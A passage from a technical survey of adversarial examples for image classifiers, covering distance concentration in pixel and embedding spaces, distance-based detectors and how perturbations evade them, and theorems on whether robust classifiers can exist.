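The estimates also measure how much the distances to near neighbours differ, whether or not images lie on a surface. For k = 20, the CIFAR-10 estimate of 26 means that log(T₂₀/T_j) averages 1/26, so the 19 nearest images are on average about 4% closer than the twentieth. For an image of static among 50,000 others, the cube model gives about 0.3%. Real neighbours are therefore much easier to rank, although 4% is still not large.

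### Distances between classes

Separating photographs by class doesn't give narrow ranges of distances, since the spreads of 15% to 33% above are already within single classes. The distances in the earlier example of two clouds of static do fall into several narrow ranges, and *Spectral Properties of Radial Kernels and Clustering in High Dimensions* (2019) gives the same result for mixtures of Gaussian clouds with equal variance in every direction. If photographs behaved the same way, a detector could learn one range for frogs and another for trucks.

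Classes of photographs also overlap in pixel space. *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (2025) compares histograms of Euclidean distances within and between classes. The histograms separate well for handwritten digits but hardly at all for celebrity faces grouped by hair colour. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) labelled test images from Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, by their nearest training image in pixel space, and 21% of the labels were wrong.

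Yet images of different classes are almost never extremely close. Yang and colleagues measured the maximum-norm distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. In all four datasets they studied, every such distance was more than twice the usual attack budget, except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
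|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Exact duplicates with conflicting labels are rare. *OCCAM* (2024) found none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images and 8 among 40,000 ImageNet images.

This separation concerns only the smallest distance, so it is not evidence of concentration, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that image space is orderly enough for distance-based defences. By the cube model, the closest of the 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 static images would be about 0.92 apart in the maximum norm, against a typical 0.98. In CIFAR-10 the closest pair from different classes is only 0.212 apart, so distances between real images extend much lower.

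The result also does not carry over to the Euclidean distances that most detectors use. Two images separated by 0.212 in the maximum norm can be as little as 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance, much less than the Euclidean length of 1.74 for a perturbation of 8/255 in every channel.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of image space each class occupies shrinks rapidly as resolution rises. A class can occupy a tiny share of the space without the distances within it falling in a narrow range, just as a thin sheet can have almost no volume and still be very wide.

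### Published histograms for embeddings

Distances between embeddings are closer to those in the mixture of clouds. *LEMoN* (2024) embedded 40,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and plotted the distances between all pairs. Same-class and different-class distances each formed a single hump that looked normal. A statistical test also found no departure from normality, but it used samples of only 100, so it would miss all but large departures. A bell shape also doesn't show that the distances fall in a narrow range, because a bell curve can have any width.

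*Hierarchical Models* (2020) scaled the embeddings to length 1 before comparing them. The distances between many pairs were then near a common maximum, as they would be in a single concentrated cloud. But a logarithmic histogram, which makes rare values visible, also showed a variety of shorter distances. *Hierarchical Models* attributes these to related images, which share a source and so lie closer together. Whether any of these ranges of distances is narrow enough for a detector depends on how unevenly the embeddings fill their space, which differs between networks.

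### The clean range in pixel space

For a detector, the relevant spread is that of its score across clean images, not that of all pairwise distances. Suppose the score is the root-mean-square distance to a reference set from the image's own class. By the split at the centre given earlier, this score depends only on the image's distance from the class average, and its relative spread is about half that of the distance. The score's relative spread is therefore 10% to 16% for the CIFAR-10 classes, 7% to 12% for the ImageNet classes and 0.4% for static of CIFAR-10 size.

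Using only the nearest references probably makes this worse. Huang and colleagues note that in a model where images differ in contrast, the low-contrast images are closest to everything and so fill most neighbourhoods. In a typical class, images one standard deviation either side of the average distance from the centre lie at 0.75 and 1.25 times that average. The root-mean-square distances from two such images to the whole class differ by 27%. If their nearest neighbours all lie at 0.5 times the average distance from the centre, the distances to those neighbours differ by 49%.

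Pixel space therefore lacks the narrow clean range that the detection hypothesis assumes, at least for scores that measure how far away other images are. Scores built on the ratios between neighbour distances, like the one Ma and colleagues use, need a separate test. If scores are normally distributed, an FPR95 of 9% requires an attack to shift the score by three standard deviations. To do that, the attack would have to change an image's distances by 1.2% on static, by 29% to 47% on CIFAR-10 photographs, depending on the class, and by 22% to 35% on the ImageNet classes.

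## How much does a perturbation change an image's distances to other images?

A perturbation within the usual budget changes an image's distances to other images by far less than the 29% to 47% that a detector with few false alarms would need on CIFAR-10 photographs. Random noise the size of that budget increases the distance between two static images by 0.3%, and a deliberate perturbation can leave the distance unchanged.

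### What the perturbation adds

Let x be the original image, η the perturbation and y a reference image. Multiplying out the new squared distance gives

‖x + η − y‖² = ‖x − y‖² + 2η·(x − y) + ‖η‖².

The cross term, 2η·(x − y), is positive if the perturbation points away from y, negative if it points towards y, and zero if it is perpendicular to the line between the two images. The squared length of the perturbation, ‖η‖², is always positive and the same for every reference image.

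Suppose that each of the 3,072 coordinates of a static image moves by the full budget of 8/255, with each move independently and equally likely to be up or down. The perturbation then has length 1.74, the most the budget allows, so ‖η‖² is about 3.0. The cross term averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1.4, because the directions of the moves do not depend on y. A typical squared distance therefore rises from 512 to about 515, and the distance from 22.63 to 22.69. The increase of 0.07 is small compared with the spread of 0.24 among clean distances. A detector that used a single distance would have an AUC of about 58%.

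An attacker who targets one particular distance can change it much more. Moving every channel away from its value in y makes the cross term about +64, roughly 20 times the perturbation's squared length. The distance grows to 24.1, six standard deviations above average. Moving every channel towards its value in y instead shortens the distance to 21.2. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length 1.74 cannot change any distance by more than 1.74. Within that limit, the change depends more on the perturbation's direction than on its size.

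### Adding up many small shifts

A single distance is a poor test for noise partly because reference images differ from one another. The squared distance between two static images has a standard deviation of 10.9, but variation in the query alone gives a standard deviation of only 4.1. Averaging over a large reference set removes the variation due to the references. As shown earlier, the average squared distance to the set equals the squared distance to its centre, ‖x − c‖², plus a constant.

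For static in the unit cube, c is uniform mid-grey, and ‖x − c‖² has mean d/12 and standard deviation √(d/180). With d = 3,072, these are 256 and 4.1. Random sign noise still adds 3.0, which is now 0.73 standard deviations. The cross term slightly widens the distribution of noisy images, and the AUC is about 70%.

The shift grows in proportion to d, but the spread grows only in proportion to √d. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many coordinates as a 32 by 32 image, so the shift is seven times as large relative to the spread, or 5.1 standard deviations, which gives an AUC above 99.9%. Distance concentration therefore makes unstructured noise detectable, at least in static, and more so at higher resolution.

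This idealised calculation lets pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1. In a valid image, noise that would push a channel past either limit must be clipped. This affects only about 3% of moves, all in channels already near black or white, but these moves add the most to the distance from mid-grey. Clipping them halves the shifts, to 0.36 and 2.5 standard deviations, and lowers the AUCs to about 60% and 96%.

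### One distance constrains one direction

Random noise has almost no component along the line from the centre to the image, so nothing offsets its squared length. An attacker can supply the offset. The distance to the centre stays the same if

2η·(x − c) + ‖η‖² = 0,

which requires the perturbation to have an inward component of length ‖η‖²/(2‖x − c‖). As a share of the perturbation's own length, this is ‖η‖/(2‖x − c‖). For static it equals √3 × 8/255, or 5.4%, whatever the dimension, because both lengths grow like √d. The other component, perpendicular to the line, can still be 99.9% as long as the whole perturbation.

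The attacker starts with perturbation signs unrelated to the image and reverses some of those that push a channel away from mid-grey. Each reversal lowers η·(x − c) by ε/2 on average. The total reduction needed is dε²/2, so the attacker must reverse dε signs, a fraction of the coordinates equal to the budget ε. That is 96 of 3,072 coordinates or about 4,700 of 150,528, which is 3.1% in both cases.

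The correction also weakens the attack only slightly. If each sign was chosen to raise the classifier's error, a linear estimate is that reversing a random 3.1% of them removes about 6% of the attack's effect. Reversing the signs of the least influential pixels removes less. High dimension separates random noise from clean static by five standard deviations, but it does not increase the effect lost to this correction.

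Each additional distance a defender checks adds only one constraint. With 100 reference images, the altered images that keep all the original distances still form a surface of 2,972 dimensions. If an attacker removes the part of a random perturbation that lies along the directions to those references, the perturbation loses about 3% of its squared length on average.

Such corrections would matter more if a classifier could be fooled in only a few directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. For a network with ordinary training,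 the perturbations became noticeable to the eye only beyond the 50th direction. An attacker who has to give up several directions therefore has many others that work nearly as well.

### Changing the neighbours without changing the distances

An attacker can also change which references are nearest. The squared length of the perturbation adds the same amount to every squared distance, so only differences between cross terms can reorder the references.

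Suppose a static image has 50,000 references, and one of them, y, is at the average distance of 22.6. An attacker brightens each channel of the static image where y is brighter than mid-grey and darkens each channel where y is darker. The distance to y falls to about 21.6, while the distances to the other references rise by about 0.07. The closest of the others is then at roughly 21.7, so y usually becomes the nearest neighbour, overtaking about 25,000 images. Its new distance is ordinary for a nearest neighbour, so a detector that used only this distance would probably miss the change.

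A small perturbation can change an image's nearest neighbours because the distances were nearly equal to begin with. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) derives the general relationship for image search. As the local intrinsic dimensionality rises, the perturbation needed to lift an image to a given rank becomes more predictable and smaller relative to the distances involved. Distance concentration therefore helps attackers change an image's neighbours as well as helping defenders detect noise.

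### The same noise on correlated images

The five standard deviations above depend on static having thousands of independent coordinates. In photographs the noise adds just as much to the squared distance, but the clean distances vary far more. For Gaussian data with effective dimension r, the squared distance to the centre has a relative standard deviation of √(2/r). If each coordinate has variance v on average, noise shifts the squared distance by

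(ε²/v) × √(r/2)

standard deviations. The number of pixels does not appear in this expression. The table compares static with Gaussian data that have the same average variance per pixel, 1/12, but an effective dimension of 20.

| Images | Coordinates | Squared length of noise | Clean standard deviation | Shift in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 3,072 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.73 | 70% |
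| Static | 150,528 | 148 | 29 | 5.1 | over 99.9% |
| Effective dimension 20 | 3,072 | 3.0 | 81 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Effective dimension 20 | 150,528 | 148 | 3,970 | 0.04 | 51% |

The signal nearly disappears, and higher resolution no longer restores it. Halving the variance per pixel would double the shift, but only to 0.07 standard deviations. The same conclusion holds without assuming Gaussian data. At this average variance, noise lengthens the distance to the centre by about 0.6%, whereas Huang and colleagues found that this distance varies by 20% to 33% within a CIFAR-10 class.

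Shen (2026), in *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, proves a general version of this for Gaussian noise. The variance of the noisy squared distance is the variance of the clean one plus two contributions from the noise, so variation among clean images never cancels out. This variation can obscure the noise even when the data have low intrinsic dimension. In Shen's example, half of the clean data lie at the origin and the other half at a single point some distance away. The gap between the two points can hide any small amount of noise from a detector that uses only the distance to a fixed centre.

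Other statistics do better. Several recent papers examine how diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can work without the noise level as an input. In *The Geometry of Noise*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026) consider clean data confined to a flat subspace and measure how far a noisy point lies from that subspace. Dividing this distance by the square root of the number of dimensions outside the subspace estimates the noise level. If the images had 3,072 coordinates and the subspace 100 dimensions, the estimate would typically be within about 1.3% of the true value. Differences between clean images do not affect the estimate, because those differences lie within the subspace.

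*Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026) proves that the noise level can be recovered from one noisy sample whenever the data's intrinsic dimension is low enough, even if the data don't lie in a flat subspace. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) reports a simulation on real data that supports this. The weakest noise in its plots is equivalent to about 14 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, nearly twice the usual attack budget.

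Random noise in photographs may therefore well be detectable, though not from the distances to other photographs. These results also assume that the noise is independent of the image, whereas an adversarial perturbation depends on it. If clean images lay exactly on the subspace, an attacker could avoid detection only by staying on it, which is much more restrictive than keeping one distance fixed. But real photographs have fine texture and sensor noise that put them some distance R from any such subspace. A perturbation whose component outside the subspace is shorter than 2R can leave R unchanged, using the same kind of correction as before.

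### Measurements on real attacks

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured how far attacks move CIFAR-10 images. They divided each adversarial example's distance from its original by its distance from the nearest other image in the training or test set. They used attacks limited either in the maximum norm or to the matching Euclidean length.

| Budget per channel | Maximum-norm attack | Euclidean attack |
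|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 4/255 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 8/255 | 7.5% | 8.8% |

The ratios varied little between images, with a standard deviation of just under two percentage points at the largest budget. An adversarial example is therefore much closer to its own original than to any other image, but the defender can only measure its distances to the other images.

The true ratios for pixels scaled from 0 to 1 are probably about twice as large. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports an average squared difference of 0.1284 per coordinate between a CIFAR-10 image and its nearest neighbour, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. That corresponds to a distance of about 19.9, or 9.9 on the scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1.74 is 8.8% of 19.9, which matches the figure for the Euclidean attack. Roth and colleagues therefore seem to have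 used the wider scale, on which a step of 8/255 changes the picture half as much. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.74 would be about 18% of the distance to the nearest neighbour.

A perturbation can change the distance to the nearest neighbour by at most 18%, and only if it points straight towards or away from that neighbour. A perpendicular perturbation would lengthen the distance by about 1.5%. Even 18% is too little for the detectors considered so far. The limit of 1.74 also applies to the root-mean-square distance from an image to its class, which is typically larger than the distance to its nearest neighbour. An attack can therefore change that score by at most about 18% of its average, much less than the 29% to 47% needed. In pixel space, the second step of the detection hypothesis fails for scores that measure how far away other images are.

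Roth and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples can be identified by their distance to the decision boundary. They estimated this distance with an attack that looks for the shortest route to another class. It averaged 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for natural images, so the natural images were slightly closer to a boundary. The prediction changed, on average, 43% of the way along the straight line from an original image to its altered version. This suggests that attackers at this budget need only part of the perturbation's length to change the prediction and can use the rest for the corrections described above.

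Attacks differed most clearly from random noise in their effect on the network's features, its embedding of the image. Roth and colleagues compared attacks with noise of about the same length in pixel space and found that the attacks moved the features significantly farther, and more in the direction that separates the true class from the predicted one. Two perturbations with nearly the same effect on pixel distances can therefore have very different effects on the embedding.

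Their detector uses this sensitivity rather than distances to reference images. It adds random noise to an input and records how the classifier's scores change. The changes tend to favour the original class if the input is adversarial, and have no consistent direction if it is a natural image. The noise raises the original class's probability but rarely makes it the most likely class. On their best CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught 99.1% of attacks and flagged 0.2% of clean images.

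Roth and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that optimised each perturbation over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that its effect would survive the added noise. The detection rate on the same network fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images flagged. They considered this detection rate remarkably high against an attacker who knows how the defence works. Later assessments of the field are harsher. Kaul and colleagues write that adaptive attackers routinely bypass the earlier detection methods.

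## Why can so small a change alter the classifier's answer?

A perturbation at the usual budget covers less than a fifth of the distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour, and attackers seem to need only part of that budget. One explanation is the high dimension of the image space. If the inputs that a classifier gets wrong have a non-negligible total probability, then almost every other input lies close to one of them because of concentration of measure, whatever the classifier. This argument is rigorous for images of random static and several other idealised distributions. Photographs violate its assumptions, but small changes also fool classifiers of photographs, and do so more easily at higher resolution.

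### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million test points. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along the inner sphere, so its true class never changed. The attack still found errors, on average 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

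Their theorem explains why. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative share. The errors lie farthest from everything else when they form a single cap around a pole. But almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches nearly that far. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making the network 100,000 times more accurate only slightly more than doubles the distance. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit.

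A classifier avoids adversarial examples only if its error rate is exactly zero. A network whose structure suited the task learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. When the same network was trained on only a million points, it had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion.

### The general argument

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that data need not lie on a sphere for small changes to alter a classifier's answer. Their proof needs only the concentration function α(b), the largest share of a distribution that can lie farther than b from a set holding half of it. Suppose the classifier errs with probability greater than α(b₁).

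1. More than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise the inputs farther away would hold at least half of the probability, and at most α(b₁) of the distribution could lie more than b₁ from them. The errors all lie more than b₁ from them, and have a larger probability than that, which is a contradiction.
2. The inputs within b₁ of an error now hold more than half of the probability themselves, so all but α(b₂) of the distribution lies within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

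The theorem applies to any measure of distance for which α falls quickly. One such measure, for images whose channels are independent, is the number of channels an attacker changes. The inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use for this case implies that if a classifier gets 1% of such images wrong, an attacker can raise its error rate to at least 99% by changing at most 169 of the 3,072 channels in each image, or 1,178 of 150,528 in larger images. That limit falls from 5.5% of the channels to 0.8%.

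### A bound for images in the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the requirement that the classifier makes errors. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the unit cube, and write U for the highest value of the class's probability density. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

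1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published statement has 2π in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct using the proof.) Two classes that each fill half of the cube evenly have U = 2. With ε = 1, the probability is at least 98.6%, although two images of random static at CIFAR-10 size are typically 22.6 apart. The formula does not depend on the dimension, so a length of 1 is also enough at 224 by 224, where the typical distance is 158.

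The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, but in that case the new label can be correct. Suppose the classifier sorts images of random static by whether their average brightness is above or below mid-grey. Shifting every channel by four steps in 255 moves more than 99% of these images across the dividing line, and the shifted images belong to the other class. The result is troubling only if such small changes leave the true class the same, as they do for photographs.

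The guarantee is also much weaker in the maximum norm. A classifier that checks only whether one channel of one pixel is above half intensity divides images of static evenly, but a budget of 8/255 can change its answer for only 6% of them. Shafahi and colleagues note that sets of this kind nearly attain their bound, so a better proof could not improve it much.

### When the bound becomes empty

The bound's weak point is U. At the Euclidean length of a full 8/255 perturbation, 1.74, the bound falls to zero once U exceeds about 150,000. Density multiplies across dimensions, so even a slight restriction on each channel can push U past that limit. For example, if a class of static images never uses the brightest of the 255 steps in any channel, U is at least (255/254)^3,072, or about 175,000, which is high enough to reduce the bound to zero.

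Such a class is hardly safer than ordinary static, because stretching its images by one part in 254 restores the full range and moves each image by at most 0.22. An empty bound therefore means only that this theorem doesn't settle whether a classifier can be robust.

The correlations that spread out the distances between photographs also cause a deeper problem for the argument, because they leave room for errors to lie far from most images. For Gaussian data, the errors can lie farthest from everything else if they occupy one end of the axis with the largest variance. If they hold 1% of the probability, their average distance from a random point is at least 2.33/√(2r) of the typical distance between points, where r is the effective dimension. This minimum is 3% for 3,072 equal eigenvalues but 37% for an effective dimension of 20.

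Gilmer and colleagues found that errors on MNIST could lie much farther from a typical digit than they do for an ordinary convolutional network. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. The network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. Concentration of measure cannot account for that gap, so much of the network's fragility must come from where training put the decision boundary.

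### Robustness needs localised and separated classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked which distributions do allow a robust classifier. Suppose a classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs when an attacker can move each one by a Euclidean distance ε, with all images scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. They prove that at least one class must then have all but δ of its probability in a set of volume at most

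C·exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The proof rests on how little volume a high-dimensional region keeps away from its edge. Shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% removes all but about four parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume. An image that is safe from attack must lie in this tiny core, so a class with mostly safe images must fit inside it.

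Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a property that works against robustness.

Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition, under which at most a share γ of each class may lie within 2ε of the sets that hold the other classes. A classifier can then assign each set, together with a margin of ε around it, to its own class. Its failure rate under attack is at most δ + γ.

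In one example, the data lie on a sphere of radius 1. The first class occupies a small cap, where the distances of its points from the pole are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at the edge of the cap separates them. An attack of size 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across this boundary and, in high dimension, almost none of the second, because nearly all of the second class lies near the equator. The first class has infinite density at the pole, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues places no limit on robustness here, and a robust classifier exists.

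The evidence that photographs of different classes are separated is encouraging but incomplete. The gaps between CIFAR-10 classes reported earlier come from a finite collection of images, whereas the theorem by Pal and colleagues requires sets that also contain nearly all future images of each class. The theorem also proves only that a robust classifier exists and gives no general way to find one.

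### The same pictures at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real classes are localised and how resolution affects attacks. Comparing MNIST with ImageNet would mix the effect of dimension with that of subject matter, so they reduced the same high-resolution images to several sizes. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
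- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

Localisation was measured by enclosing each class in a box aligned with its principal axes and computing λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of dimensions. The class therefore occupies a volume of at most exp(−λn). When image size increased from 32 by 32 to 96 by 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, this means the geometric mean of the box's widths fell from 0.45 to 0.05.

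The rise in λ is probably real but somewhat overstated. A box in 27,648 dimensions needs more images than any class contains, so the experiment used about 30,000 altered copies per class, made by flipping, rotating, cropping and similar operations. Even with 30,000 independent Gaussian samples, sampling error would raise λ by about 0.4 at the largest size and by almost nothing at the smallest. The measured increases are between 1.4 and 2.1. But altered copies of a few hundred originals are far from independent, so the sampling error could be larger.

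Even the smallest of these values, a λ of 0.80, implies a density U of at least exp(0.80n). At that density, the cube bound guarantees nothing unless the attacker changes the average channel by about half of its full range.

They then attacked 192 networks, covering four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three collections. For each network, they found the smallest distortion that made it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows their results for the most robust network at each size, converted to the root-mean-square change per channel in steps of 1/255.

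| Collection | 64 by 64 | 128 by 128 | 256 by 256 | 400 by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

As resolution rises, the classes become more localised, which undermines the unavoidability theorems, yet attacks become easier. The total Euclidean length of the perturbation grows from 2.9 to 4.6 for VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 for Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.2 for ResynthDB. But distances between images grow about 6.25-fold over the same range of resolutions, so the perturbations shrink relative to those distances by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8.

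For static, the theory predicts a constant length, which is a 6.25-fold relative decrease. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness then grows exactly in proportion to the image's width, so there is no relative decrease. Real pictures fall between static and these enlarged digits.

Networks with ordinary training became much more fragile as the digits were enlarged, although the task had not become any harder. With adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, the distance needed to fool it doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem allows. This suggests that the extra fragility came from training rather than from the dimension of the space. CIFAR-10 classifiers were also far easier to fool than classifiers of digits enlarged to 56 by 56, although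 the two kinds of image have almost the same number of coordinates. This supports the view that fragility depends on the data and not only on the dimension.

Training may not fully explain the results of the newer study, in which adversarially trained networks also became easier to attack at higher resolution. But the attack used in training stopped as soon as it changed the prediction, which is gentler than pushing each image to a fixed budget. Higher-resolution versions of a photograph also contain real detail that enlarged digits lack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle how much of the increased vulnerability is due to the geometry, the data or the networks.

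They also examined targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. If every class region occupies at least a fixed share V of the cube, reaching a chosen one requires an extra distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π) in any dimension. For V = 0.1 this is 0.86, which becomes negligible relative to the distances between images as they get larger. The theorem again assumes a bounded density, but the measurements mostly agree with the theorem. On VegSeed, the mean squared distortion of a targeted attack was 3.8 times that of an untargeted one at 64 by 64 and 2.3 times at 400 by 400. On ResynthDB, however, the ratio rose again at the highest resolutions.

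### Why random noise rarely does the same

If errors are so close, random noise might be expected to run into them. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain why it seldom does. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance ε. An attack can put its whole length into the direction that crosses the boundary. A random perturbation puts only about 1/√n of its length there, or 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image. For noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, the chance of crossing is at most

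½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

A classifier can be accurate and resistant to random noise, yet still be vulnerable to small adversarial changes. In one model, two classes each fill a ball of radius 1, the centres are 0.1 apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them. By the model's formulas, in 3,072 dimensions the classifier is right on at least 98.9% of points, and an attack of length 0.1 can fool it on at least 98.9%. Random noise of up to that length produces a wrong answer at most 4.2% of the time.

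Real networks are also often fooled by small chosen changes but rarely by random changes of similar size. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found that a small chosen change could fool them on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, limiting their length to a multiple of the smallest successful attack they had found. When the limit was twice that length, at least one of the 2,000 changed the answer for 0.17% of images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, a standard network could be fooled on 94% of images, but random perturbations of up to ten times the attack's length changed the answer for only 2.5% of those.

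The CIFAR-10 figures, however, are too high for a flat boundary, so the boundary must be close to the images in more than one direction. At ten times the attack's length, the formula gives each random draw about a one in ten million chance of crossing a flat boundary. At that rate, 2,000 draws should change the classifier's answer for at most 0.02% of images, but they changed it for 41%.

Paiton and colleagues found that a small change in any of the 50 perpendicular directions described earlier can move an image into another class. On a network with ordinary training, moving images by 0.25 cut accuracy from 95% to 2% in the nearest direction and to 10% in the tenth. Moving them by 0.5, less than a third of the 1.74 that an 8/255 budget permits, reduced accuracy to zero in each of the first ten directions. The boundary was usually about as close between these directions, though in many cases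 the search left the range of valid pixel values before reaching it. These results are evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

The component of random noise that lies within these 50 of the 3,072 directions is about 13% as long as the noise itself. If the noise is ten times as long as the shortest attack, that component is about 1.3 times as long as the attack. This probably helps to explain the 41%, although the two studies used different networks.

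Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the images and flattens it. With a perturbation of length 0.5, the adversarially trained network was 65% accurate in the nearest direction and 87% accurate in the tenth, compared with 91% on clean images. Training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did, which again suggests that much of the fragility is not an inevitable result of the image space.

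### What this leaves for a detector

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that detecting adversarial examples on the spheres is hopeless. These examples are ordinary points of the sphere that the network misclassifies, so nothing about the point itself shows that someone chose it. A typical misclassified point has correctly classified points close by.

A detector gives the classifier a third answer, "don't know", which Shafahi and colleagues list as a possible way around their theorems, but it barely helps for static. If a classifier assigns half of the cube to each of two labels, at least 99% of images lie within 0.93 of any given label's region. If a detector rejects 10% of clean images, half from each label, this distance to an accepted image with the given label rises only to 0.98. Even rejecting half of all clean images raises it only to 1.20. These figures follow from the inequality behind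 the cube bound and hold for every detector.

If classes are localised, so that photographs occupy a tiny part of image space, a detector could reject almost everything outside that part with few false alarms. An attacker could still alter images so that they are rejected, but could no longer count on finding a nearby image that is accepted and misclassified. However, the detector would need a model of the shape of the part that photographs occupy, and distance to other photographs describes that shape only crudely.

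High dimension also weakens the signal in a distance score. In static at 224 by 224, noise at the full budget shifted the squared distance to the centre by 5.1 standard deviations, but an attacker can use less than the full budget. If a classifier gets 1% of static images wrong, a perturbation of length 1.86 is enough to reach an error from 99% of static images at any resolution. A perturbation of that length with no component towards the centre shifts the score by 0.8 standard deviations at 32 by 32 but 0.12 at 224 by 224, where the AUC is about 53%. For photographs, the perturbation needed also shrinks relative to the distances between images as resolution rises, while the relative spread of those distances hardly narrows.

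## What changes when distances are measured inside a neural network?

In pixel space, the perturbation budget keeps an attack from shifting an image's distances enough to be detected, but it does little to limit how far the embedding moves. Changing pixel values by a few steps out of 255 can move an embedding most of the way to that of an unrelated photograph. The second step of the detection hypothesis, which failed for pixels, can therefore succeed here. Detection depends on where the embedding ends up, because its distances look unusual between the class clusters but normal well inside the wrong one.

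### How a small pixel change becomes a large move

Write φ(x) for the embedding of an image x. For a small perturbation η, the first-order approximation is

φ(x + η) ≈ φ(x) + Jη,

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each pixel channel. Each entry is the rate at which that embedding number changes as that channel brightens.

As with the decision boundary described earlier, an attack can concentrate on the few directions that matter, while random noise spreads over all of them. Suppose J stretches m directions in pixel space equally and maps the rest to zero. A perturbation along the stretched directions moves the embedding √(n/m) times as far as random noise of the same length, where n is the number of channels. With n = 3,072 and m = 10, it moves the embedding about 18 times as far.

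Experiments show the same contrast between random noise and adversarial attacks. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 training images, and the embeddings stayed almost as tightly grouped by class as before. Adversarial attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 destroyed the grouping.

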